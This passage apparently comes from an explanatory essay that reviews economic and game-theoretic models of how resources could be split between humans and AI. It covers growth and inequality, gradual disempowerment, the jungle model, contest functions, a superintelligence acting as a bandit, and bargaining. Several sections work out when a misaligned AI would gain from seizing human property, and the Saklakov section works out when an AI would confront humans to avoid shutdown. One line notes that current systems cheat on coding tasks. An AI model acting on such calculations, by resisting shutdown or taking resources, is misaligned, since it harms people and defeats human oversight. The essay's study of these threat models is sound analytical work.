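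If everyone then faced the same taxes, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, inequality would settle at a high level. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient for income of perhaps 0.95, where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all of it. The US figure is now 0.42. If the rich instead keep saving at higher rates and earning higher returns, inequality keeps rising.

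Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up with what. Suppose a venture triples the money put into it half the time and otherwise loses it all. If an investor stakes everything each round, their expected wealth grows by 50% a round, but they have only one chance in 1,024 of having anything left after ten rounds. Under the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, they would stake a quarter of their wealth each round, and it would typically grow by about 6% a round. Trammell and Patel report that if people save equally and have the same opportunities, those who invest roughly by this rule almost certainly end up with nearly everything. The investor who stakes everything has the higher expected wealth throughout, so this is another case where expected shares and likely final shares differ.

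In Trammell and Patel's account, the world ends up belonging to those who start richest, save most, take about the right amount of risk, and commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. These owners need not be human. An AI that could hold property would have no spendthrift heirs and no living costs beyond its own upkeep, and Trammell and Patel note that AI systems may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy. The AI's only disadvantage might be its lack of starting wealth. The prediction that the heirs of today's rich will own the galaxies therefore assumes that humans continue to own and direct the capital, and that someone enforces their claims.

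In a comment under the essay, one of the researchers who developed the idea of gradual disempowerment disputes the first of these assumptions. The researcher expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, because fast technical change creates new kinds of capital and AI systems will know better than humans which kinds are worth having. Humans cannot simply buy a slice of everything, because they will not know everything there is to buy. Trammell and Patel's figures lend this worry some support. Private firms, which most people cannot invest in, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. If human portfolios missed the fastest-growing companies and grew 10 percentage points a year more slowly as a result, AI owners' share of capital could rise from 1% to half in 46 years. A law against AI ownership would keep humans as the legal owners, but the AI systems that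 chose the investments might still control them.

Trammell and Patel propose a steep, internationally coordinated tax on capital to remedy inequality among humans. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) disputes both that labour's share of income will go to zero and that such a tax is essentially the only way to contain inequality.

Any remedy also has to settle whether citizens get income or control. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives citizens money and leaves the machines with their owners. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, and "universal basic capital" gives each citizen shares and, in some versions, votes. For the most control, they imagine equipment that its citizen-owner could switch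 off, much as workers today can strike.

The case for control is that democracy and the welfare state developed when elites needed workers, and may not outlast that need. Trammell and Ho think this could be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support the old and the disabled, and taxpayers comply partly because the legal system they fund punishes cheating. This support shows that transfers can survive when the recipients produce little. It is weaker evidence about a world where no humans produce much, because today's pensioners live among workers who vote and expect to grow old.

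### Gradual disempowerment

Owners in the patience model intend to end up with more, but humans might also lose their share without anyone intending it. *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), traces this slow route to takeover through the economy, culture and the state. These systems have served people reasonably well partly because they could not run without people. A company that keeps a human manager in every decision must give up the manager or lose business to a faster rival. A government has less reason to keep its workers educated and healthy if it is funded by taxes from AI companies rather than by income tax.

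According to the comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, voting might not be enough to keep humans in control of the state. Humans have kept that control partly through elections, but also because officials and soldiers were human and because people could revolt. AI would weaken all of these safeguards at about the same time as it replaced labour. The comment's other reason is that human wishes are products of culture, so if AI systems came to shape the culture, people might vote for their own loss of influence.

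In this model, the winner may be hard to identify. The fastest-growing companies and agencies gain a larger share of resources. Once no human can redirect them, control lies with the organisations or with the AI systems inside them, even if none of those systems has a recognisable goal of controlling the future.

A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* asks how shareholders lose their purchasing power, and why no politician wins an election by promising to stop the waste while voters go hungry. The difficulty of investing in a fast-changing economy partly answers the first question. The second is harder to answer, because the process must be slow enough to need no coup, yet voters must still be unable or unwilling to react. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that people could deal with the problems as they emerged. Its guess is that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as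 likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to AI need not be bad, since an aligned system might decide better than selfish, short-sighted humans.

Much depends on whom the AI serves. If everyone had a faithful AI adviser, people could ask where a policy was leading and get an honest warning in time, though the warning would help only those who could still act on it. Defenders of the gradual story reply that companies and states will deploy most AI systems, and that a system that faithfully serves an institution helps it pursue its goals, whatever they are.

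### Whether good values can compete

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether perfect alignment would end the trouble. He distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a guard to protect the children, the guard's work still serves the parent's values. Carlsmith thinks human labour will almost certainly be uncompetitive in the long run, but human values could still compete if capable AI systems worked to advance them.

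Carlsmith distinguishes two ways competition can ruin things. In an arms race, both sides would be better off with a trustworthy agreement to keep smaller arsenals. Better technology for making and checking commitments might solve such problems, but it would not help if one side's values gave it an edge that no agreement could remove. His main example is "locusts", agents that want only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one. A paperclip maximiser would accept a deal to stop this waste because it needs the matter for paperclips, but a locust would not, because it values the burning itself.

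More ordinary handicaps could do similar damage. Good agents may refuse to lie or to use methods that cause suffering. They may also stop to think about what is worth doing, and spend resources on making sure their successors keep the same values.

If a group's values slow its growth, its share of resources shrinks more the longer growth lasts. Suppose two groups start with half the resources each and grow until together they use all of the Sun's output. If one group's scruples make its growth rate 1% lower than the other's (9.9% a year instead of 10%), it ends with about 42%. If they make its growth rate 10% lower (9% a year), it ends with about 4%. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured how much good values would slow a space-faring economy. They suggest that a group can survive a small handicap if growth stops at a fixed limit, and that the main danger is a large handicap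 or competition that never ends.

A commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. On that estimate, ignoring locusts would lose only around 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about wars nobody has fought. He also allows that a locust world might not be worthless, because locusts would need the intelligence to build spacecraft and outthink rivals, and consciousness might come with that intelligence.

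The obvious protection is to stop anyone from creating locusts or growing large enough to threaten everyone else. Carlsmith believes the best futures probably need a good deal of this, but he dislikes that it requires an authority able to limit reproduction, technology and expansion everywhere. Such an authority could become tyrannical or stagnate, and it is unclear whether any authority could maintain that control indefinitely.

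This comes from a disagreement about whether an agent's values affect how well it competes once power is secure. One side expects any sufficiently capable agent, whatever its values, to be able to copy the most successful strategies ("strategy-stealing"), so the outcome would reflect the values that existed when power became secure. The other side points out that this requires every copy and successor to keep the original agent's values over very long periods. Agents that do not mind what their successors want can expand and redesign themselves more freely, so competition would favour them.

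A single ruler of everything could end outside competition, but its own parts might still grow at different rates, so it would have to police them for as long as it lasted. The paperclip maximiser would face the same pressure and would have to make sure that each new generation of machines kept the goal of making paperclips.

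## Force and property: when the strong can take what others own

In the growth models, nobody takes anyone else's property, so a claimant can fall far behind and still keep its land, shares and machines for as long as it wants them. In models of force, claimants keep only what they can defend or what stronger claimants have some reason to leave alone.

### The jungle economy

The simplest model of force is the jungle, an economy that runs on power instead of exchange, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described in 2007. Every agent has a rank in strength, and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. Taking uses up no resources, the weak cannot join forces, and the model does not specify where strength comes from. The jungle is in equilibrium when no agent would gain by taking more from anyone weaker.

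Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, adds an AI to this jungle. Humans have strengths between 0 and 1, and the AI starts with no resources. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use one more unit, then in the only equilibrium it has everything, including whatever nobody held before. Starting shares don't affect the result. In the toy world, if A (the misaligned AI) is the strongest, it ends with all 100 units even though it began with 0.01, and if B (the small group that controls AI companies) is the strongest, B ends with all 100.

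How much the AI wants matters as much as how strong it is. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and A, the AI, is the strongest but wants only 40. If B, the strong humans, come next and want as much as they can get, they take the other 60, and C, everyone else, gets nothing. An AI with limited wants therefore helps weak humans only if the strong humans' wants are limited too.

Gans uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Present methods of making paperclips require particular metals and machines, so such an AI would have no use for most of the world. But it could invest in research on turning other materials into paperclips. In Gans's model, it keeps investing until one more unit of resources spent on research makes only one more unit usable, and by then it may be able to use everything.

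Strength also has a price. A newly built paperclip AI has no special ability to take things, so Gans lets it buy strength $y$ at a cost $c(y)$. It can then take the holdings of every human weaker than $y$. If $f(s)$ is what a human of strength $s$ holds, the AI chooses $y$ to make

$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y)$$

as large as possible. It goes all the way to $y = 1$ if each further step up the ranking always brings in more than it costs.

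Suppose humans hold equal amounts that add up to 1 unit, and reaching strength $y$ uses up $ky^2$ units. With $k = 0.4$, every step gains the AI more than it uses, so the AI takes the whole unit after spending 0.4 of a unit on becoming strong enough. With $k = 1$, steps beyond $y = 0.5$ would use more than they gain. The AI robs the weaker half of humanity, spends half of what it takes on strength and leaves the stronger half alone. Gans adds that the AI can only use what it has already taken for each step, so the first step must require no resources. Persuasion and honest trade are the usual suggestions for how an AI could get started.

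### Gans's argument for self-restraint

Gans then drops the assumption that the AI can make itself stronger without help. He supposes instead that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power is one of the tasks that needs a specialist. The paperclip AI would therefore have to build a second AI whose goal is to accumulate power.

This puts the paperclip AI in the position humans were in when they built it. Gans says a control problem exists when a new AI has different interests from the agent that switches it on, is stronger than that agent, and wants more resources than that agent and all weaker agents hold combined. The power-seeking AI meets all three conditions. It would take the paperclip AI's resources and use them to gain more power, and nobody would make any paperclips. A paperclip AI that foresees this would not switch on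 the power-seeking AI.

The paperclip AI would still build AIs that do research, since they cannot seize anything. The research AIs would not build a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason the paperclip AI would not. Every AI in this world has to get its resources by voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that a paperclip AI could not make humans worse off.

The paperclip AI might try to avoid the problem by giving the specialist a better goal, such as gathering resources and handing them over. Gans doubts this would work. Once the specialist had done its job, it should switch itself off, but it could never be certain that nobody would need it again, and switching off is irreversible. It might therefore keep gathering power, using resources that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips.

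Gans concedes that his conclusion depends on his assumption about self-improvement. If an AI can make itself more capable while keeping its original goals, it needs no specialist, and the earlier result holds again: the AI takes everything whenever gaining strength takes few enough resources. He leaves open which case is more realistic. The assumption looks fragile for software, because an AI that wants there to be more paperclips could run copies of itself that want the same thing. The argument also doesn't rule out people building a power-seeking AI themselves, for instance for an army, if they misjudge their ability to control it.

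### What an advantage in strength is worth

In the jungle, the slightest advantage in strength is worth everything. Real conflicts are less clear-cut, and economists describe them with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's strength or effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. In the most common form, which economists associate with Gordon Tullock, a side with strength $x$ facing a side with strength $y$ gets

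$$\text{share} = \frac{x^m}{x^m + y^m}.$$

The exponent $m$ sets how decisive an advantage in strength is. At $m = 0$, strength makes no difference and each side gets half. At $m = 1$, shares are proportional to strength. As $m$ grows without limit, the stronger side's share approaches 100%, as in the jungle.

| Division of strength | $m = 1$ | $m = 2$ | $m = 5$ | $m = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
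| 51 to 49 | 51% | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |
| 90 to 10 | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula also covers cases that favour the weak. At $m = 0.5$, a side with 1% of the total strength gets about 9% of the prize.

Nobody has measured $m$ for a conflict between humans and AI, but it depends partly on whether each side keeps what it wins locally. Suppose a war consists of 101 separate battles, and the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning each. If each side keeps the ground it wins, the stronger side can expect about 60% of the territory. If the side that wins more battles takes all the territory, the stronger side has about a 98% chance of getting everything, roughly the same as at $m = 10$. Wars in which early victories give a side the means to win later ones are closer to the second case.

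A first strike that disarms the other side also makes $m$ high, as does a weapon that will work on every target if it works on one, such as an exploit for software that most of the world's machines run. Strong defences, long distances and places to hide lower $m$. It is also lower when a side that cannot win may still be able to ruin the prize for the winner.

Writers on AI use Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. How large the lead must be depends on $m$. To get 99% of the prize, a side must be $99^{1/m}$ times as strong as its opponents, which is 99 times at $m = 1$, about 2.5 times at $m = 5$, and about 1.6 times at $m = 10$. Two people can therefore agree about how far ahead an AI will be and still disagree about whether it could take over, because they expect different kinds of war, with different values of $m$.

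Alliances matter more when $m$ is high. Suppose A has a strength of 40, and B and C have 30 each. At $m = 1$, A gets 40% whether or not B and C unite. At $m = 5$, A gets 12% against a united B and C, but 68% if all three fight separately. The jungle model rules out coalitions, which removes the main defence of a majority whose members are individually weaker. AI systems could also form coalitions, and a thousand AIs that each pose little danger might together be the strongest party.

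### How much of the prize the fighting uses up

The examples above take strength as given. If the sides instead decide how much to spend on fighting, part of the prize disappears. Let two equal sides compete for a prize worth $V$, each choosing how much to spend. Side 1's payoff is

$$V\frac{x^m}{x^m + y^m} - x.$$

When both spend the same amount $x$, one more unit of spending raises side 1's share by $m/4x$. Spending stops being worthwhile when $Vm/4x = 1$, so each side spends

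$$x = \frac{mV}{4}.$$

At $m = 1$, each side spends a quarter of the prize, so together they use up half of it. In Wei Dai's race for a second galaxy, for example, each player burns a quarter of a galaxy. At $m = 2$, the two sides together spend the prize's full value, and neither gains anything on average. Above $m = 2$, no pair of spending levels is stable, because each side would always want either to outspend the other slightly or to give up. Waste also grows with the number of contestants. With $n$ equal sides and $m = 1$, they use up $(n-1)/n$ of the prize, which is two thirds for three sides and 99% for a hundred.

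Spending also depends on how much each side wants the prize. If an AI values the prize nine times as much as its human opponents do, it spends nine times as much in the $m = 1$ case and wins 90%, even though both sides have equal access to weapons. People who care little about distant galaxies would do little to defend them.

These calculations assume that the sides have enough resources to spend a large fraction of the prize on fighting. In the toy world they don't, because A, B and C together own 1 unit and the other 99 belong to nobody. If B and C fought A together for those 99 units at $m = 1$, both sides would spend nearly everything they had. Only about 1% of the pool would be wasted, but that 1% is the entire present economy, including whatever keeps people alive. A war that uses up a small fraction of all future resources can therefore still ruin everyone who lives through it.

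Fighting is wasteful, so both sides can usually gain from a settlement, and the likely result of a fight influences the settlement's terms. Several writers argue that even without a settlement, a powerful AI would not take everything.

### The superintelligence as a bandit

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks when a misaligned superintelligence would profit from robbing humans. In his model, the AI needs zinc to make paperclips, humans own the zinc, and the AI gives no weight to their welfare. He works through four cases, removing one human protection at a time.

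In the mildest case, governments can still punish the AI. If it expects to be punished for stealing, it trades instead, because being caught would leave it worse off than paying. The threat is credible only if humans would lose less by punishing the AI than they lost to the theft. An AI could therefore get away with many thefts that are each too small to be worth punishing.

Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it rivals. Several superintelligences each dominate their own territory, and humans can move some of their production from one to another. Let $S$ be what the local AI gets in a period if it takes everything, $T$ what it gets if it takes only enough to keep people from leaving, and $s$ what it gets each period after they have left. With a discount factor $\delta$ (the value it puts on a unit next period compared with a unit now), it prefers restraint if

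$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta(S - s) \ge S - T.$$

With invented values of $S = 10$, $T = 4$ and $s = 1$, the AI holds back if $\delta$ is at least about 0.67.

The same inequality applies to the third case, in which a single AI has no rivals and humans have nowhere to go. Here $s$ is low because people who have lost everything have little means or reason to produce more. A patient AI therefore taxes people instead of taking everything, as a dictator does when he expects to stay in power for a long time. Thompson thinks it might bind itself to a fixed tax rate to encourage production. He notes that slavery fits the same model, with an owner who feeds and educates slaves only to the extent that doing so is profitable.

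His last case is the bleakest on paper. The AI has one opportunity to take from humans and no stake in their future. Thompson borrows the solution from Peter Leeson's work on traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Humans produce only enough to live on, so that there is nothing worth stealing. An AI that wants more zinc has to pay for it in advance, and humans then produce it. The AI does so if

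$$\beta \ge \frac{I}{E},$$

where $\beta$ is how much it values a delayed delivery compared with an immediate one, $E$ is what a purchase is worth to it and $I$ is what it gets by ignoring humans altogether. If a purchase is worth 5 and ignoring humans is worth 3, $\beta$ must be at least 0.6. A less patient AI leaves the humans alone, and they stay poor.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that humans cannot punish, escape or persuade to care about the future. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects a rival or a newer model to replace it has less reason to wait. In the example above, an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 taxes humans if its position is secure. If it has a 35% chance of losing that position each period, its effective discount factor falls to about 0.62, and it takes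 everything immediately.

The credit case also leaves out the effort humans would save by taking the payment and producing nothing. In the model, they always keep their promise to produce, because the AI would otherwise seize what little they have. If the model counted this saved effort, some humans would default, and the AI would be less willing to pay in advance.

A larger weakness is that only the value of their output protects humans in the last two cases. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, the principle that a producer who is better at everything still gains by leaving some tasks to others. An AI might leave zinc production to humans, for example, because it has better uses for its computing power. But humans also occupy land and use energy, which an AI could want for its own machines. Suppose it clears people off their land and its machines then produce 6 units a period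 there, where a tax on humans would have brought in 4. In the inequality, $s$ is now greater than $T$, and no discount factor below 1 satisfies it. A patient AI has even more to gain from the seizure, because it places more value on the higher output in later periods. Producing less would not help humans either, because the AI no longer wants what they produce.

Even where Thompson's argument holds, human lives and some human income are better protected than human control over resources. An AI that can take everything and chooses to take 60% also decides whether people keep the remaining 40%. If control means deciding what a resource is used for, the AI may control close to 100% from the start.

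### When confrontation pays

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the AI is already strong enough to take what it wants. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) looks at an earlier moment, when humans can still switch the AI off and it has to decide whether to stop them.

The AI earns a reward $r$ in every period while it runs, and it discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$. If it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability $p$ each period. If it confronts them, it pays a one-off cost $C$, loses one period's reward and can never be shut down afterwards. The gain from confrontation is

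$$\Delta = \left(-C + \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}\right) - \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

Setting $r = 1$ and $\Delta = 0$ gives the largest loss the AI would accept to confront humans. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1% risk of shutdown each period, that is about 49 periods' worth of reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a 10% risk, it is only 3.7. An AI with $\gamma = 0.5$ and a 50% risk would not confront humans even if it lost nothing beyond one period's reward, because it values that reward more than the later reward it would gain. Patience makes the AI safer in Thompson's model, where it protects the income it gets from humans, but more dangerous in Saklakov's, where it protects its own future from them.

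Saklakov then lets humans choose whether to trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI choose whether to cooperate or fight. His main theorem states that stable peace is possible only if $\Delta < 0$, meaning the AI would be worse off fighting than cooperating. If $\Delta$ is positive, the AI would attack anyone who trusted it, so humans who know this strike first. The proof is informal and fails when $\Delta$ is exactly zero. The AI then gains nothing by switching from cooperation to fighting, so trust and cooperation still form an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, though a fragile one. A negative $\Delta$ doesn't guarantee peace either. Humans who wrongly believe that the AI would gain by fighting may still attack it, and Saklakov points out that checking the sign of $\Delta$ for a complex system could be computationally intractable.

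His AI never fails when it attempts a takeover, and this assumption has a large effect. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability $q$ and is otherwise shut down at once. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 1% risk of shutdown and no other losses, the attempt is worthwhile only if $q$ is above about 51%. If humans reduce the risk of shutdown to 0.1%, $q$ has to be above 92%. On these figures, reducing the risk that humans shut the AI down raises the chance of success it needs before attempting a takeover.

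In Saklakov's model, an AI gains only safety from shutdown by taking over, so an AI that faced no risk of shutdown would have no reason to fight. This no longer holds if the AI also wants the resources that humans own. If controlling the world's resources raised the AI's reward tenfold, a takeover attempt with slightly more than a 10% chance of success would be worthwhile even with no risk of shutdown. The model leaves out this motive, but questions about final shares of resources are mostly about it.

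### Whether human property would survive

Some people who expect AI to transform the economy also expect today's owners to stay rich, so that someone who holds shares in an AI company now might end up owning planets or galaxies. Others think this confuses a legal record with the power to enforce it. A title deed is an entry in a government database, and states ultimately enforce it with police and soldiers. Spanish forces took the Aztecs' gold once they had the upper hand. If an AI obeyed only the head of the company that built it, the board of directors might be unable to dismiss him even if it had the legal right to.

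People could also lose their property without open theft. A superintelligence that honoured every contract might still persuade people to sign away what they owned. An AI that cared about people might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it was built, and might redistribute everything.

Owners whose property rights are secure can still fall behind, as in the growth models. Europe's landed aristocracies entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and dominating politics. Many kept their estates but still lost most of their relative wealth, because the growth was in factories and railways that others built. Even if every contract is honored, incumbents who lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of investment will have half their original share after 69 rounds.

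The more optimistic accounts describe specific ways ownership could last. AI companies already write documents that set out how their systems should behave, including that they should obey the law. If training made powerful systems follow such a document faithfully, they might respect property law along with other laws. The people able to change the rules would mostly be rich owners with little wish to do so, and changing them secretly would require many employees to cooperate. Critics reply that present systems sometimes cheat on programming tasks despite their instructions, which suggests that more powerful ones might not follow the rules faithfully either. A group of insiders might also find it easier to change the document than outsiders suppose.

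In another scenario, a small group gains control of a superintelligence, disagrees about what to do with the universe and decides to divide it. Each member gets a region, and AI systems built for the purpose enforce the boundaries. The regions would be a kind of property, but they would not necessarily go to today's owners, because the group would be more likely to split the universe among its members than to honour the claims of shareholders who took no part in the takeover.

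A model by the biologist John Maynard Smith shows how respect for possession might arise without law. Animals compete for a prize and can fight or back down. Suppose the prize is worth 2, an injury is a loss of 4, and each animal is equally likely to be the holder or the intruder. If all of them follow the rule "fight for what you hold, and retreat from what others hold", each gets 1 on average. An animal that always fights would get only 0.5, because half the time it meets a holder who fights back. An animal that never fights would also get 0.5. The rule is therefore stable, and it resembles property. But this result depends on the animals being evenly matched. A fighter that always won without injury would get 2 from every encounter, so it would have no reason to follow the rule. In this model, AIs of similar strength have a reason to respect each other's holdings, but nothing protects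 humans unless they can still do damage.

### Assadi's argument that AIs would protect property

The AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* presents Assadi's proposal to let advanced AIs own property, so that they come to depend on the same system of property rights that protects humans. AIs with lasting goals would have the right to earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and hold land or shares. Unlike Thompson, Assadi does not assume that AIs need anything humans make. Humans might live entirely on income from their property. Assadi works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

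Assadi's central example is Alaska. Everything people own there is worth about \$1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the US Constitution and divide it among themselves. One reason they don't is that everybody else would wonder whether their property would be taken next. People who expect to lose their property also stop investing and working hard. Assadi cites Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war in those years, so confiscation cannot explain the whole collapse.

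This argument doesn't require respect for property to be a human instinct. Assadi notes that hunter-gatherers typically share what they kill and punish those who refuse, so respect for private property seems to have spread because it was useful. AIs might adopt it for the same reason.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objects that the Russian example involves robbing people who produced things. If humans produced nothing, AIs could rob them without reducing output. The AIs could rob only those who don't contribute, so a productive AI would have no reason to fear being robbed too.

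Assadi answers that productive AIs would expect to become obsolete. Suppose there are three generations of AI, each more capable than the one before. The oldest still does useful work, but it will one day live on its savings, as humans do. If it helps set a precedent for taking everything from the unproductive, it will eventually lose its own savings too. Even AIs that could never become obsolete might hold back from taking property, because weaker AIs that felt threatened could strike or demand higher wages.

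Filan points out that the strongest AIs could instead destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror can do. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first, and that an efficient economy would probably still need small, cheap systems for simple work. Both treat the security of future computers as an open question. Assadi also considers that upgrades might keep AIs from ever becoming obsolete, and asks why humans could not then be upgraded too, perhaps as digital emulations of human minds. Filan thinks upgrading an AI might well be easier, since engineers can design it for that purpose and keep records of how they trained it.

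### Could AIs respect only each other's property?

Assadi's argument fails if AIs can take what humans own without making each other feel less secure. History suggests that selective respect for property can last a long time. European settlers in the Americas and Australia enforced contracts and land titles among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. Settlers did not usually conclude that their own property would be taken next, because they saw the victims as a different kind of people.

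Whether AIs could do the same depends on how clear the line is. Separating humans from AIs is much safer for AIs than separating the productive from the unproductive, because a productive AI may later become unproductive but will never become a biological human. Assadi's obsolescence argument works only if AIs would see an attack on humans as an attack on the obsolete, and they could prevent that by making an agreement that covered only AIs. The line would be harder to keep if humans and AIs owned companies jointly, if AIs held debts that humans had to repay, or if some claimants were digital copies of human minds. Seizing human property would then directly damage AI property. This is the strongest argument for Assadi's proposal, because it relies on shared contracts rather than sympathy or fear.

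On a rough calculation, human property also gets safer as its share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose AIs own 99% of all wealth and humans own 1%. If seizing that 1% adds more than about a 1% chance that the AIs later lose everything they own, the seizure isn't worth it to them. If humans own half, the AIs could double their wealth by seizing it, and the same small risk would not deter them. Growth that reduces humans to a small fraction of the economy might therefore protect what they still own, as long as AIs don't need the particular land and energy that humans use.

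AIs could also take property in ways that alarm nobody. Modern states tax wealth and force owners to sell land, and their economies keep working. A tax of 2% a year on the property of owners who do no work would halve their holdings in about 35 years, and a productive AI might welcome the tax if the revenue paid for roads or defence. Assadi's examples are strongest against sudden, total confiscation.

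The argument also holds only if there are many AIs with separate interests. A single AI with a decisive strategic advantage would not need to reassure others that their property is safe, and neither would a coalition whose members already trust one another. Either might still keep property rules for its subordinates, as some dictators do, but it could decide whom they covered. Where several AIs do need a shared system of property, they would give up very little by honouring human titles to houses and companies on Earth. They would have much less reason to honour a human claim to half the reachable galaxies, because they would lose half of everything and no AI's existing property depends on that claim.

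## Bargaining between humans and AI over shares

War destroys part of what the sides are fighting over, so both can usually do better by agreeing on a split. In the toy world, suppose the misaligned AI (A) would have a 60% chance of winning a war against the small group that controls AI companies (B) and everyone else (C) combined. The war would destroy 20 of the 100 units, and the winner would take the rest. A can expect 48 units from fighting, and B and C can expect 32 between them. Both sides prefer any deal that gives A more than 48 and B and C together more than 32.

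In general, let $w$ be A's chance of winning and $L$ the fraction of the pool that war destroys. Both sides gain from peace if A's share lies between

$$w(1-L) \quad \text{and} \quad 1-(1-w)(1-L).$$

The distance between these limits is $L$. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* shows that whenever war is costly, there is therefore a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, whichever side is likely to win.

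To predict which settlement they reach, economists often use the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, meaning what each side gets if bargaining fails. If humans would get $d_H$ and the AI $d_A$, the solution is the agreement that makes the product of their gains, $(u_H - d_H)(u_A - d_A)$, as large as possible. A later version raises the human gain to the power $1-p$ and the AI's gain to the power $p$, where $p$ is the AI's bargaining power. If each side's payoff is simply its share $x$ or $1-x$ of the pool, humans get

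$$x = d_H + (1-p)(1 - d_H - d_A).$$

Each side receives its disagreement payoff plus part of what the agreement saves. With equal bargaining power, A gets 58 units and B and C together get 42. If A has a bargaining power of 0.9, perhaps because it is more patient or can make firmer commitments, A gets 66 and they get 34. The formula does not include the 0.01 units A owns today.

### Peaceful agreements that leave humans worse off

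B and C are right to accept 42 units, because refusing would leave them with 32 on average. The agreement wastes nothing and is better for both sides than war, but B and C still get less than half of the 100 units they would have had if A had never existed.

The preprint *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) builds a theory on the difference between two benchmarks. A bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get if it refused the terms. But a side gains from the relationship only if it does better than its no-interaction baseline, which is how well off it would be without the other side. If one side can hurt the other, the weaker side's disagreement payoff can be well below its baseline. The threats that upset strategy-stealing work in the same way. An AI can also do this harm without violence, by outbidding people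 for land and energy and so reducing what they would have left if they refused its terms.

Mohseni challenges the hope that humans and AI will need each other and so both stay better off together, whatever the AI cares about. He borrows "mutualism" from biology, where it means a relationship between species that benefits both.

### What an AI will pay for human help

In Mohseni's model, the two sides divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share $x$, which gives them a payoff of

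$$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx},$$

where $s$ is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had the whole unit and $s$ was 1, so their baseline is $b_H = 1 - e^{-1} = 0.632$. AI raises $s$, and humans can then reach the same payoff with a smaller share, $x_h = 1/s$. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for humans, they need only $x_h = 0.1$.

The AI has a goal of its own and uses the remaining resources to pursue it. Its output towards that goal is

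$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \kappa(1-x) & \text{if } x \ge \bar{x} \\ \theta\kappa(1-x) & \text{if } x < \bar{x}. \end{cases}$$

The AI may also care how well humans do. If it gives their payoff a weight of $\alpha$ and its own goal the remaining weight, it tries to maximise

$$u_A(x) = \alpha\,u_H(x) + (1-\alpha)\,G(x).$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\kappa$ | Capability: the AI's output per unit of resources |
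| $\bar{x}$ | The share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going |
| $\theta$ | Independence: the fraction of its productivity the AI keeps without human help |
| $\alpha$ | Alignment: the weight the AI puts on the human payoff |
| $\delta$ | The fraction of their baseline that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| $\gamma$ | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its maximum output |

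Suppose first that the AI doesn't care about humans at all, so $\alpha = 0$. Without them it produces $\theta\kappa$. If it gives them a share large enough to keep them working, it produces $\kappa(1-x)$. Paying them is worthwhile only if $x < 1-\theta$, and humans are better off than before AI only if $x > x_h$. A share that satisfies both sides therefore exists only if

$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h).$$

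With $x_h = 0.1$ and $\bar{x}$ no larger than that, exchange can protect humans only while $\theta$ is below 0.9. An AI that would be 60% as productive without people will trade up to 40% of the resources for their help. One that would be 95% as productive will trade at most 5%, half of what humans need. Capability cancels out of the condition because a more capable AI produces proportionally more both with and without human help.

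The argument from comparative advantage shows at most that humans add something, so that $\theta$ is below 1. The condition also requires that what they add be worth more than the share that restores their old standard of living.

Even when an acceptable share exists, humans may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives them only enough to keep them working, or their disagreement payoff (what they would get if bargaining broke down) if that is higher. If $s = 10$, $\bar{x} = 0.05$ and humans would lose half their baseline in a breakdown, they get a payoff of 0.39 instead of 0.632, even if the AI cannot produce anything without them. When Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameters, an acceptable share existed in 62% of them, but humans got one without any alignment in only 37%. These percentages reflect the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

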